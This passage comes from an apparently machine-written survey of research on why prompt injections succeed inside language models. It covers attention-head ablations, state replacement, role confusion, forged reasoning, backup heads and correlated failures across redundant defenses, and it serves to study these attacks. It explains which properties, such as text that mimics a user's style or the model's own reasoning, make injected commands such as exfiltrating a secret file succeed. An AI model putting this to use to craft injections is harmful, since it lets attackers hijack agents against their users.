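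The table supports the threshold less well than the confidence results do. Its totals rise gradually, which would happen whether each case had its own sharp threshold or none did. Adding 1 or 2 also turned fewer partial cases than failed attacks into successes, although the partial cases should have changed most easily if they were closest to the boundary. Partial success may often mean that the agent completed only some of the attacker's steps, which doesn't necessarily put a case near any boundary.

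Attention in these layers isn't the only thing that decides the outcome. With 10 added, the 120 heads in the five layers were probably attending almost entirely to the injected text from the last position, but 17 of the 32 failed attacks still failed.

### Why most attacks survived the block

The block left 19 of the 28 successful attacks (68%) working, which is unsurprising because the injected instruction could still reach the last position in other ways. The last position could attend to the injected text in the other 11 ordinary attention layers, and the 48 running-state layers could carry the instruction forward. Positions between the injected text and the reply could also attend to the instruction and pass it on. By layer 31, the last position may already have held the instruction.

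The attacker can therefore benefit from redundancy, as the user can. The $t+1$ rule for an opponent who can only block routes applies here with the roles reversed, since the experimenter blocks routes and the attacker sends the message. Even if no two of the three blocks reversed the same case, they reversed at most 16 of the 28 attacks, so at least 12 succeeded whichever single block was applied.

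This doesn't prove that those 12 attacks each had several complete routes. A single indirect route, such as one through the markers that close the email, would have escaped all three blocks. The attacks may also have differed in how far they outweighed the user's instruction. Suppose the injected text has a strength of 10 through the blocked layers and 6 through everything else, and the user's instruction has a strength of 5. The block leaves 6 against 5, so the attack still works. If the user's instruction had a strength of 7, the same block would make the attack fail, even though the attacker's routes were the same.

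Blocking all three groups at once would help separate these explanations. If the attacks relied mainly on direct reading, with many redundant pathways, the combined block should reverse many more of them than the separate blocks did. If indirect routes carried most of the instruction, many attacks would survive the combined block too. Chen and colleagues don't report such a test. Xu and colleagues found that direct reading accounted for most of a text's effect in ordinary prompts, but a successful attack may work differently.

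In another test, Chen and colleagues took an earlier and a later version of each attack and swapped the states at the last position between them in the same five layers. The swap changed the outcome in only one or two of 28 cases, so they conclude that the later versions worked by redirecting attention, not by changing the model's internal representation. But the small effect doesn't rule out an important change in the states, because the swap left the rest of the context in place and the model could read the original version again in later layers.

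### Replacing the state at the last position

A much larger share of attacks failed when researchers replaced the whole state at the last position of the prompt in a late layer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, gave five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the role of a customer service agent and tried to make them abandon it. When a model obeyed an attack, they reran the attack and replaced the state at that position, in one chosen layer, with the average state from runs in which the model had resisted.

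In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a linear probe could tell attacks from harmless questions at every layer with at least 80% accuracy. Replacing the state at the last position had little effect through layer 18, but at layer 24 it made the model resist in about 90% of cases. In all five models, the most effective layer was between 63% and 91% of the way through, and replacing the state there reversed 77% to 92% of successful attacks. Information about an attack was therefore present many layers before a change at the last position could stop it.

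Wen and colleagues checked that the replacement didn't merely disrupt the model. For prompts that Qwen3-4B sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted, substituting the average resisting state raised the chance of resistance from 57% to 93%. Substituting the average obeying state left it almost unchanged at 54%, and random noise of the same size lowered it to 15%.

This is good causal evidence about the last position, but it doesn't locate a small group of heads, because replacing the state there cuts every route into it at once. An early replacement may fail because later layers read the attack again. Layer 24 itself contributed little. Replacing only its attention output reversed 21.4% of attacks, as did replacing only its feed-forward output. Most of the signal had arrived from earlier layers, and Wen and colleagues describe layer 24 as a relay.

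They also found that replacing just eight directions out of the state's 2,560 dimensions still reversed 81% of attacks. So the difference between obeying and resisting is fairly simple to describe at that point. Producing that difference may still take many heads, since any number of heads can write along the same direction.

The results are much weaker outside the original setting. On two public collections of more varied attacks, the highest reversal rate was about 12%. On two collections with more standardized wording, the rates were 66% and 70%, compared with 32% and 13% for random noise. All of these attacks arrived in the user's message. For 600 indirect injections placed in retrieved documents, the best replacement reversed 43.3% of attacks, the same as random noise. Wen and colleagues suggest that averaging over such varied documents blurred the signal. The finding is therefore not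 established for an injection like the one in the invoice.

### How many heads are involved

Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, tested individual attention heads for causal effects. They studied batch prompting, where a company saves money by putting several users' questions into one prompt. A malicious user can then add an instruction that affects everybody's answers, such as appending a link to each one. These attacks had an average success rate of 92.5% against GPT-4o and 64% against Llama 3.2 3B.

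In Llama 3.2 3B, they compared each attacked prompt with a copy that differed by a single word, so that the instruction applied to "this answer" instead of "every answer". The two prompts had the same length and nearly the same content, which rules out the dilution problem in comparisons that add text. Yue and Yao ran the model on the attacked prompt and replaced one head's output at a time with its output from the harmless copy. They scored the effect as

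$$\text{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(c) - P(c)}{P(c)} + \frac{P(a) - P^*(a)}{P^*(a)}\right],$$

where $a$ is the first token of the attacker's content, $c$ is the token the model should write instead, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the replacement.

Three heads in layers 12, 13 and 15 were among those that stood out across 100 prompts, and they attended mostly to the attacker's instruction. Yue and Yao call them interference heads. Changing any one of them changed the token probabilities, which is causal evidence about those particular heads. But a replacement can score high even when the attack still succeeds. If it raised the right token's probability from 5% to 10% and lowered the attacker's from 80% to 64%, the score would be 0.625, a large effect, but the attacker's token would still be far more likely. The 100 prompts also used only five different instructions,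 and Yue and Yao don't say how many interference heads there are in total or report replacing several at once.

The counts from these studies vary widely because they measure different things:

| Study | Model | What the number refers to | Heads |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Hung and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Heads whose attention most clearly signals an injection | 3 of 1,024 |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Heads in the probe that detects an injection | about 10 of 1,152 |
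| Qin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Heads in the probe that predicts obedience | 100–300 of 1,152 |
| Yue and Yao | Llama 3.2 3B | Heads named for a strong individual effect | 3 of 672 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | Heads blocked together, reversing 32% of attacks | 120 of 384 |

Three heads are enough to detect an injection in Llama 3 8B, but that doesn't mean an attacker needs only three heads to take over the model, or that protecting those three would stop the attack. The number of heads each probe uses depends partly on a penalty that favors smaller sets and tends to drop a head if others already supply its information. Qin and colleagues made this penalty 60 times as strong for the detection probe as for the prediction probe, which accounts for some of the gap between 10 heads and several hundred. However, stronger penalties also made the prediction probe less accurate.

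Replacing heads one at a time can miss important ones too, since other heads may make up for the change. Blocking 120 heads together avoids some of that problem but doesn't show which of them mattered. To estimate how many heads an attack needs, researchers would have to disable growing sets of heads until the attack stops working, while checking that the model can still do the user's task. That number would apply only to one model and one kind of attack, and it would differ from the number of clean heads the user needs.

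### Text that registers as the user's

A model's attention heads could all work as they should, and the model could still follow an attacker's instructions if its internal states represent his text as the user's. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how often this happens. They took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each in turn in the tags for five roles (such as the user or a tool), and trained linear probes to identify the role from the model's internal states. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

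In real conversations in four models, the probes assigned text written in a user's style a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's, even when it stood between tool tags. They never gave it more than a 20% probability of being a tool's output. The states apparently represent a user's tag and a user's style in much the same way, and the style outweighs the tag when the two conflict.

This measure also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues put the same command, to send a secret file to an outsider, in web pages that an agent had to summarize. They varied only the text around the command, which in some versions stated that the command came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as the user's and 70% when it registered most strongly. A higher score still predicted success after the researchers accounted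 for the role that each version claimed for the command.

Forged reasoning showed a similar pattern. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and outside text that imitates this reasoning can register as the model's own. Across 626 attempts, the attack success rate rose from 9% to 90% as the forgery registered more strongly as reasoning. Rewriting the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the imitated style cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%.

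The rewriting shows that wording affects whether an injection succeeds. It doesn't establish that the role measured by the probes is the reason, because changing the wording alters many internal states at once and Ye and colleagues didn't edit the role signal directly. Their explanation is still plausible, particularly since the probe's score on an unchanged command predicted the outcome before the model wrote anything.

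If the study is right, the number of attention heads doesn't fully determine how well a model resists injected instructions. Twenty heads that all attend to the user's instruction offer little protection against text that registers as the user's, because a single injected sentence can attract all twenty. The study doesn't examine individual heads, so it can't show how many depend on whether text registers as the user's.

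### Attending to one name and writing another

A head can attend to the right text and still pass on the wrong content. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) shows this in an experiment that injected the competing content directly into the model's residual stream. Unlike prompt injection, this method puts no hostile text in the prompt, and an attacker would need access to the running model to use it.

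One test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which a model normally completes with "Mary". Earlier research identified attention heads that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Ou recorded the model's states on a version whose answer was "Alice" and added them to the model's states on the original sentence. In two reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the copying heads still attended to "Mary" at 100% to 120% of the normal level but wrote "Alice" to the output.

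According to Ou, the injection had replaced the content at the positions the heads were reading, and the heads copied it as usual. A map of their attention would look normal. A random injection of the same size didn't make them write either name, so the effect came from the specific content injected.

Ou found a similar result when the models had to write a haiku on a given topic and the injection supplied a different one. During the injection, the positions where the reply begins gave the requested topic two to three times as much attention as usual. The models wrote about the injected topic every time, whether or not that attention was cut off. Without an injection, the same cut made them lose the requested topic every time, while removing an equal amount of attention from random positions had no such effect.

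Strong attention to the user's request is therefore not enough to show that a clean route is working. The experiment doesn't show that injected text can achieve the same separation. An email that comes after the request can't alter the request's stored states, and an attacker who writes text can't choose the numbers in the residual stream. After the injection into the residual stream, a warning that named the true topic restored it in under 5% of replies, but the same warning corrected the model when Ou put an equivalent competing request into the prompt as ordinary text.

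## Backup routes in trained language models

Most of the attacks on Qwen3.5-27B still worked after researchers stopped five of its layers from reading the injected text, possibly because the injected instruction had other routes to the output. Models have spare capacity for ordinary tasks, since removing components from models that weren't under attack barely changed their answers.

Backup capacity is uneven. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, cites a 2019 finding that BERT, an early language model, can lose 70% to 90% of its attention heads with little effect on performance. But when researchers removed the 48 heads of a six-layer translation model one at a time, performance dropped substantially for 17 of them.

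### Heads that take over

The best-known case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one in Ou's experiment, where the missing last word is "Mary" and not "John". They traced most of the behavior to 26 heads, three of which, the name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. To remove the information about which name to write, they replaced the name movers' outputs with averages from similar sentences about other people. The gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5%.

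Eight other heads made up for the loss. Before the removal, only four of these backup heads behaved much like name movers. Two copied both names equally, and the other two favored John. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output from a different prompt. When they did this to middle layers, the rest of the network restored about 70% of what the leading answer's logit would otherwise have lost. Part of this recovery came from a later attention layer that raised the logit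 more than usual. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit and now lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models while they read ordinary text. They measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct contribution to it. If a head contributed 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final normalization step. Removing a head usually shrinks the final vector, and normalization then scales up whatever is left. No other component has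 to take over for this to happen.

### Spare parts and counterweights

Some repair occurs because removing a component also removes a later response that opposed it, rather than because a backup was waiting for the component to fail. Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's logit, and a later neuron that responds to this head subtracts 0.7. Removing the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The model appears to have repaired 70% of the damage, although it had no second source for the answer.

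Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair works like this. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for more than half of the verdict. Then they weakened this signal by degrees and measured how the contributions of 81 later directions in the residual stream changed. A spare part should do nothing until the signal drops below some level and then switch on. Instead, 68 of the 81 contributions changed roughly in a straight line,

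$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A direction with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight. If its own contribution is 1 and $\gamma$ is −3, it opposes the verdict by 2 in a normal run and supports it by 1 once the signal is gone. Someone who tested only these two points would think that a backup had switched on.

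Of the 68 directions, 52 were counterweights, as were seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 small's name task. But they chose the 81 directions for their connection with words for truth and falsity, so these proportions don't describe whole models.

Components also often oppose each other when nothing has failed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, and reverses more when that layer writes more. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this mechanism can't explain its backup heads.

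For anyone counting routes, the distinction matters because a counterweight doesn't carry a second copy of the answer, and suppression that has dropped to zero has nothing more to release. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each source of repair contributes. On the name task, they split the loss that remains at the output, $H$, into

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

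Here $D$ is the contribution of the removed heads, $R$ is the suppression that their removal releases, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalization. Removing the ten strongest name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL caused the model to restore 0.97 logits. Released suppression supplied 0.32 of this, and the other components supplied 0.51.

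Gupta and colleagues removed heads worth 0.5 logits from each of six Pythia models and found that larger models restored less. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits, leaving it slightly better than before. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12. One reason is that the small model normally suppressed the answer by about 1.1 logits and the large one by only 0.2, so the large one had much less suppression to release.

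A large model can lose several heads without much harm if many heads share the work. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested this on induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Removing the five most obvious ones destroyed 3.6% of the benefit of induction in GPT-2 large, but as much as 63.7% in another model. In Pythia 2.8B, removing a connected group of 443 of the 1,024 heads destroyed 97.1%, while removing the same number of other heads destroyed 2.9%. Five heads may have been a small part of what GPT-2 large used for the task, so this test differs from that of Gupta and colleagues, who removed an equal amount of support from every model.

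### Super weights

Spare heads don't help if they all depend on a component that has no spare. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the roughly 7 billion learned numbers in Llama-7B to zero. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.) Removing 7,000 other unusually large numbers instead, some of them larger than this one, raised perplexity only to 6.08. Zeroing the single number also changed the model's top completion of "Summer is hot. Winter is" from "cold", at a probability of 81.4%, to "the", at 9.0%.

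Yu and colleagues call such numbers super weights and found at most six in any model they examined. A super weight sits in a feed-forward layer, usually an early one, and produces a very large value in the residual stream that persists through all later layers. Restoring this value after removing the super weight recovered about 42% of the lost quality, so the value explains only part of the damage.

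Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed in five models that removing super weights causes collapse. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose 3,663-fold. In five other models, they removed weights chosen by size alone, with no measurable effect. Those models may have no super weights, or the method may have missed them, since a super weight isn't necessarily the largest weight in a model.

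A super weight is a single point of failure that is far more exposed to deliberate faults than to random ones. If one weight in Llama-7B failed at random, the odds would be billions to one against its being the super weight, but an attacker who could edit the model would choose it immediately. An attacker who can only write emails can't edit the weights. Yu and colleagues also found that the enormous activation a super weight produces has the same size and position whatever the prompt, so super weights aren't a known target for prompt injection.

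### A proof for noisy neurons

Von Neumann's threshold applies to gates that output 0 or 1, but artificial neurons output continuous numbers, which can be slightly wrong as well as completely wrong. Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, proved that reliable computation is possible with such neurons too. In their theorem, each connection fails with probability $p$, and each neuron's output carries random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If both are below certain thresholds, a network can carry out any logical formula of $N$ gates with a total error probability of at most $\varepsilon$, using a number of neurons on the order of

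$$N\log(N/\varepsilon).$$

Averaging $n$ noisy copies isn't enough, because the noise falls only to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred copies. Zlokapa and colleagues instead adapted a code from grid cells, brain cells that help animals keep track of their location.

The code stores a number as its position in several repeating cycles. With cycles of length 3, 5 and 7, the number 8 is two thirds of the way through the first cycle, three fifths through the second and one seventh through the third. To read the number back, the network scores every candidate $x$ by how well it matches the stored positions $\phi_j$:

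$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} \cos\left[2\pi\left(\frac{x}{\lambda_j} - \phi_j\right)\right],$$

where $M$ is the number of cycles and $\lambda_j$ are their lengths. Without noise, 8 scores 3, and the closest rival between 0 and 10 scores about 1.9. As the designer adds cycles, the right candidate's average score grows in proportion to $M$, while the noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$, so mistakes quickly become very rare. To correct failed connections as well, Zlokapa and colleagues wrapped this code in a further layer of repetition.

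The proof assumes that noise is random and that a designer sets the connections. It doesn't show whether a language model would learn anything similar from text.

### Language models trained with faults

In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) tested whether training can produce this kind of tolerance. They considered a chip that would save energy by running at a voltage too low for perfect arithmetic. The chip would check for errors after every four multiplications and discard all four results if it found one. To simulate this, they divided the numbers going into the attention and feed-forward calculations into blocks of four and set each block to zero with probability $p$.

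The researchers trained thousands of models, with 7.9 million to 930 million parameters, at 17 fault rates between 0 and 0.2. Every sequence of text got a new random set of faults, in both training and testing, so a model couldn't learn to work around particular broken parts. They put no faults in normalization, the additions to the residual stream or the final conversion into token scores.

McCourt and colleagues measured each model's useful capacity, $\eta/N$. Here $N$ is the size of a model that trains and runs with faults, and $\eta$ is the size of an ordinary, fault-free model that predicts text equally well. If a faulty model with 500 million parameters does as well as an ordinary one with 250 million, its useful capacity is 50%. They expected this fraction to keep shrinking with size if models protected themselves only by repetition. Instead, it fell at first and then rose again beyond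 a critical size $N^*$. Within the range they tested, the curve follows

$$\ln\frac{\eta}{N} = -c_0 - c_1 n + c_2 n^2, \qquad n = \ln\frac{N}{N_0}, \qquad N^* = N_0\, e^{c_1/(2c_2)},$$

where $N_0$ is 40 million parameters and the other constants depend on the fault rate. With invented values of $c_0 = 0.5$, $c_1 = 0.2$ and $c_2 = 0.05$, useful capacity is 61% at 40 million parameters, falls to 50% at about 300 million and recovers to 53% at a billion.

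This curve can't continue forever. With the same invented values, useful capacity would pass 100% at about 12 billion parameters, so larger models would do better with faults than without them. McCourt and colleagues therefore include another term for very large models, though the term was too small to measure in their experiments. With this term, useful capacity eventually falls to zero if faults substantially worsen the best performance that a model of any size could reach. Otherwise, useful capacity can level off.

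They conjecture that it levels off as long as faults are rare enough. Formally, there is a threshold $p_{\text{th}} > 0$ and a constant $c > 0$ such that

$$\lim_{N,D\to\infty} \frac{\eta}{N} \ge c \quad \text{for every } p < p_{\text{th}},$$

where $D$ is the amount of training data. That would resemble an efficient error-correcting code, which spends a fixed share of its capacity on protection however large it gets.

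The recovery looks solid, since it also appears in the data without this formula. The conjecture is much less certain. The curves describe models with unlimited training data, but models of the six largest sizes were trained on at most 20 tokens per parameter. McCourt and colleagues also fixed the best reachable performance at the same value for every fault rate, because their models were too small to measure it. They estimate that a decisive experiment would take about 100 million GPU-hours, compared with the 40,000 they used. Nobody has yet found an error-correcting code inside the trained models.

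Models trained without faults did badly when run with faults. At high enough fault rates, more training data made their predictions worse. Their probabilities spread over too many tokens, which rescaling could correct, but their scores were also scrambled in ways no rescaling could undo. Models trained with faults lost almost no capacity until the fault rate exceeded the one used in training. McCourt and colleagues suggest that super weights help explain the collapse, since a fault in one can ruin the output, but they didn't test this directly.

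They found that larger fault-trained models recover capacity, whereas Gupta and colleagues found weaker repair in larger ordinary models. The results may differ because the ordinary models had never trained with faults, and because their test removed chosen heads on one task instead of scattering damage across the whole network. Models may need to train with faults for their tolerance to grow with size.

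### Why this doesn't protect against injected text

The hardest part of the problem is detecting bad values and removing them, and the simulated chip does this before the model is involved. The model therefore receives a gap instead of a false value. This corresponds to $B = 0$ in the earlier inequality for captured routes, so the model follows the user's instruction as long as one clean route is left.

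Suppose 100 routes each contribute +1 toward the user's instruction. If each route independently has a 20% chance of dropping out, the total averages 80 and rarely strays more than 8 from that. If an attacker instead captures 20 routes and makes each contribute −12, the total is 80 − 240 = −160. Training can prepare a model for random dropouts because they are unrelated to what the text says. An attacker chooses text to push the model toward one outcome and can reuse whatever works, and the text stays in the context for the whole reply.

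Even this comparison understates the problem. It assumes that 80 routes stay clean, but in Qwen3-8B most heads usually read any text that the output uses, and all of these heads may be working perfectly. Training with faults teaches a model to use its whole input despite failures, and that input would include the attacker's sentence. McCourt and colleagues tested only how well their models predicted web text, so it is unknown whether this training makes a model more or less resistant to injections.

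GPT-2 small's name task shows that a model can tolerate losing heads and still be misled by its context. Removing all three name movers reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 5%. Wang and colleagues then left every head in place and inserted a harmless sentence about Mary in the middle of the text, such as "Mary had a good day". The model relies partly on detecting which name appears twice. Normally only John's does, but the added sentence made Mary's appear twice as well. The model's preference for the right name fell by about 65%, and it favored the wrong name 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause.

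Backup heads might help the attacker. Rushing and Nanda suggest that an early component may write a signal that a task needs doing, and that the first capable head to read the signal does the task. If that head is missing, a later one can still read the signal. As evidence, they fed the backup heads in the name task the state that the name movers normally read, and the backups began copying names. This mechanism would work the same way no matter who requested the task, so if a defense disabled the heads that respond to "send 900 dollars", later heads might respond instead.

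Suppression that acts as a counterweight could have a similar effect. Suppose some heads add 3 to the score of the attacker's token and suppression subtracts 1. Disabling those heads would also remove the suppression, so the score would fall by only 2. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) argues that suppression leads to the Hydra effect only when the context contains similar, redundant evidence. An attacker could supply such evidence by repeating himself.

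None of these experiments included an injected instruction, so the idea that backup heads restore such instructions is a hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda also mention informally that induction heads don't seem to get repaired, so not every task has a backup. The attacks that survived the block in Qwen3.5-27B fit the hypothesis, but they may have used layers that the researchers didn't block. A direct test would disable the heads that carry a successful injection, apply Gupta and colleagues' accounting to the attacker's next token, and check whether the model restores as much support for that token as for the user's.

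## Why routes that fail together count as one

A backup route helps only if it still works when the first route fails. If one email can make both routes fail, the backup adds no protection. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event makes several supposedly separate parts fail together.

Suppose a model has five routes that each fail 10% of the time, and its answer is wrong if at least three of them fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of a wrong answer is

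$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086,$$

or 0.86%. Now suppose that 2% of the time a common cause disables all five routes at once. Each route still fails 10% of the time overall, so without the common cause it must fail with probability $q = 0.08/0.98$, or about 8.2%. The probability of a wrong answer becomes

$$0.02 + 0.98\left[10q^3(1-q)^2 + 5q^4(1-q) + q^5\right] \approx 0.025.$$

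Adding routes shrinks only the part in brackets, so the error rate never drops below 2%:

| Routes | Wrong answers if failures are independent | Wrong answers with the common cause |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.5% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 2.0% |

Five routes are enough to tolerate two faults under the $2t+1$ rule, but this common cause makes all five fail at once. Even an unlimited number of routes that share it would do worse than five independent ones.

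The same arithmetic applies to whole safety measures. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which several safety techniques that fail independently would all fail together only once in ten billion cases. If a shared weakness could defeat all of them once in a thousand cases, adding more techniques with that weakness would not bring the risk below one in a thousand.

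### Programs written separately

The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without consulting each other and the system uses whatever output most of the programs give. The method relies on separate teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. It failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from a reference program's.

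The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. At least three failed together on 704 inputs, although the programs' failure rates imply that independent failures would have produced less than one such case.

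Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson didn't think their specification had caused the shared faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working independently make the same mistakes on them.

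Critics, mainly Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method, and his former students, objected that the task was small, the testing inadequate and the development process too casual. They cited their own experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that this experiment had counted identical faults instead of coincident failures. Two programs can fail on the same input because of quite different faults, and a vote fails either way. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics had taken part, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

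Voting still reduced failures. According to the reply, groups of three of the students' programs failed on average 0.004% of the time, compared with 0.07% for single programs. If the failures had been independent, the figure would have been only about 0.0001%. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't easily establish independence at such low rates. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 inputs, independence predicts one joint failure in ten billion, so checking that prediction would take tens of billions of tests.

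*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Agents built on 23 models each worked from the original specification in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. In the main test of a million inputs, at least two programs failed together on 429, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

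Voting among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of all possible trios never failed. The trios that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, with a maximum of 419. So voting had removed nearly all the scattered errors, and almost all the remaining errors belonged to one shared block. A vote among all 48 programs would have removed that block too, because a shared fault limits a vote only if it affects most of the voters, and 27 of the 48 never failed.

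Programs are more likely to fail together when the same model wrote them. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was below 30%.

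### A vote inside a network

The closest test of this idea inside a single network used image classifiers. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained a linear probe on each layer of a 152-layer network to identify what a picture showed. They then altered pictures slightly to make the network's final answer wrong. When the final layers classified an altered dog picture as a car, the probes on most earlier layers still identified a dog. Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on middle and late ones, and attacks on middle layers had little effect on the rest.

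This suggested that the layers could outvote an attack on any one of them. An average wouldn't work, because one layer with an extreme score could outweigh all the others, as in a transformer's residual stream. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore combined the layers' scores with a rule they call CrossMax, which has three steps:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score, so that its favorite class gets 0 and no layer can gain influence by raising all its scores.
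2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it, so that no class can win through one outlier.
3. Give each class its third-highest remaining score across the layers, and choose the class with the highest result. (For a group of separate, equally good models, use the median instead.)

In a small example with three predictors, the first scores dog 3 and car 1, the second scores dog 2 and car 1, and the third, which has been attacked, scores dog 0 and car 20. Averaging these scores favors car by a wide margin. The first step subtracts each predictor's highest score from both of its scores, which leaves 0, 0 and −20 for dog and −2, −1 and 0 for car. The second step subtracts the highest score for each class, which is already 0, so nothing changes. The medians are 0 for dog and −1 for car, so dog wins.

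The full defense also fed the network four versions of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise and shifts, and combined three such networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes. The attacker could change each color value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Under a standard set of automated attacks, the defense classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 48% of CIFAR-100 pictures correctly, without training on attacked pictures. They attribute about 10 percentage points of the CIFAR-10 accuracy to the vote among layers, 20 to combining three networks, and the rest to the multiple resolutions.

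*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found that most of this robustness disappeared under stronger attacks. The researchers trained their own copies of the models with the released code. These copies kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the standard attacks, but only 11% and 14% under adaptive attacks. An earlier version of the evaluation had a bug that allowed changes up to ten times too large, but these figures come from the corrected version. The researchers tested only 100 images per dataset, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop is far too large to be a sampling error.

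The standard attacks had failed because of gradient masking. These attacks repeatedly calculate which small changes to the picture would push the model most toward a wrong answer. CrossMax and the random noise made these calculations unreliable, so the attacks missed changes that would have worked. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, calculated the changes on that easier version, and then tested the altered pictures on the real defense. On CIFAR-10, this step alone lowered accuracy from 54% to 33%. Averaging over many random runs and searching for longer caused the rest of the drop.

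The layers had looked independent because the first attacks targeted only one layer at a time, and a picture made to fool the last layer need not fool the middle ones. Once the attackers targeted the combined prediction, they could usually find a single picture that fooled enough layers to change it.

This result fits the earlier history of such defenses. *CARE* (2024) reports that adaptive attackers had easily evaded several groups of classifiers, though it considers the general question unsettled. Small images also differ from text, where an attacker must choose whole tokens and can't make tiny numerical changes. The recent measurements for language models concern votes among whole models. These models have separate parameters and often come from different companies, so they should be more independent than the layers or heads of one model.

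### Language models that make the same mistakes

Even separately developed models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

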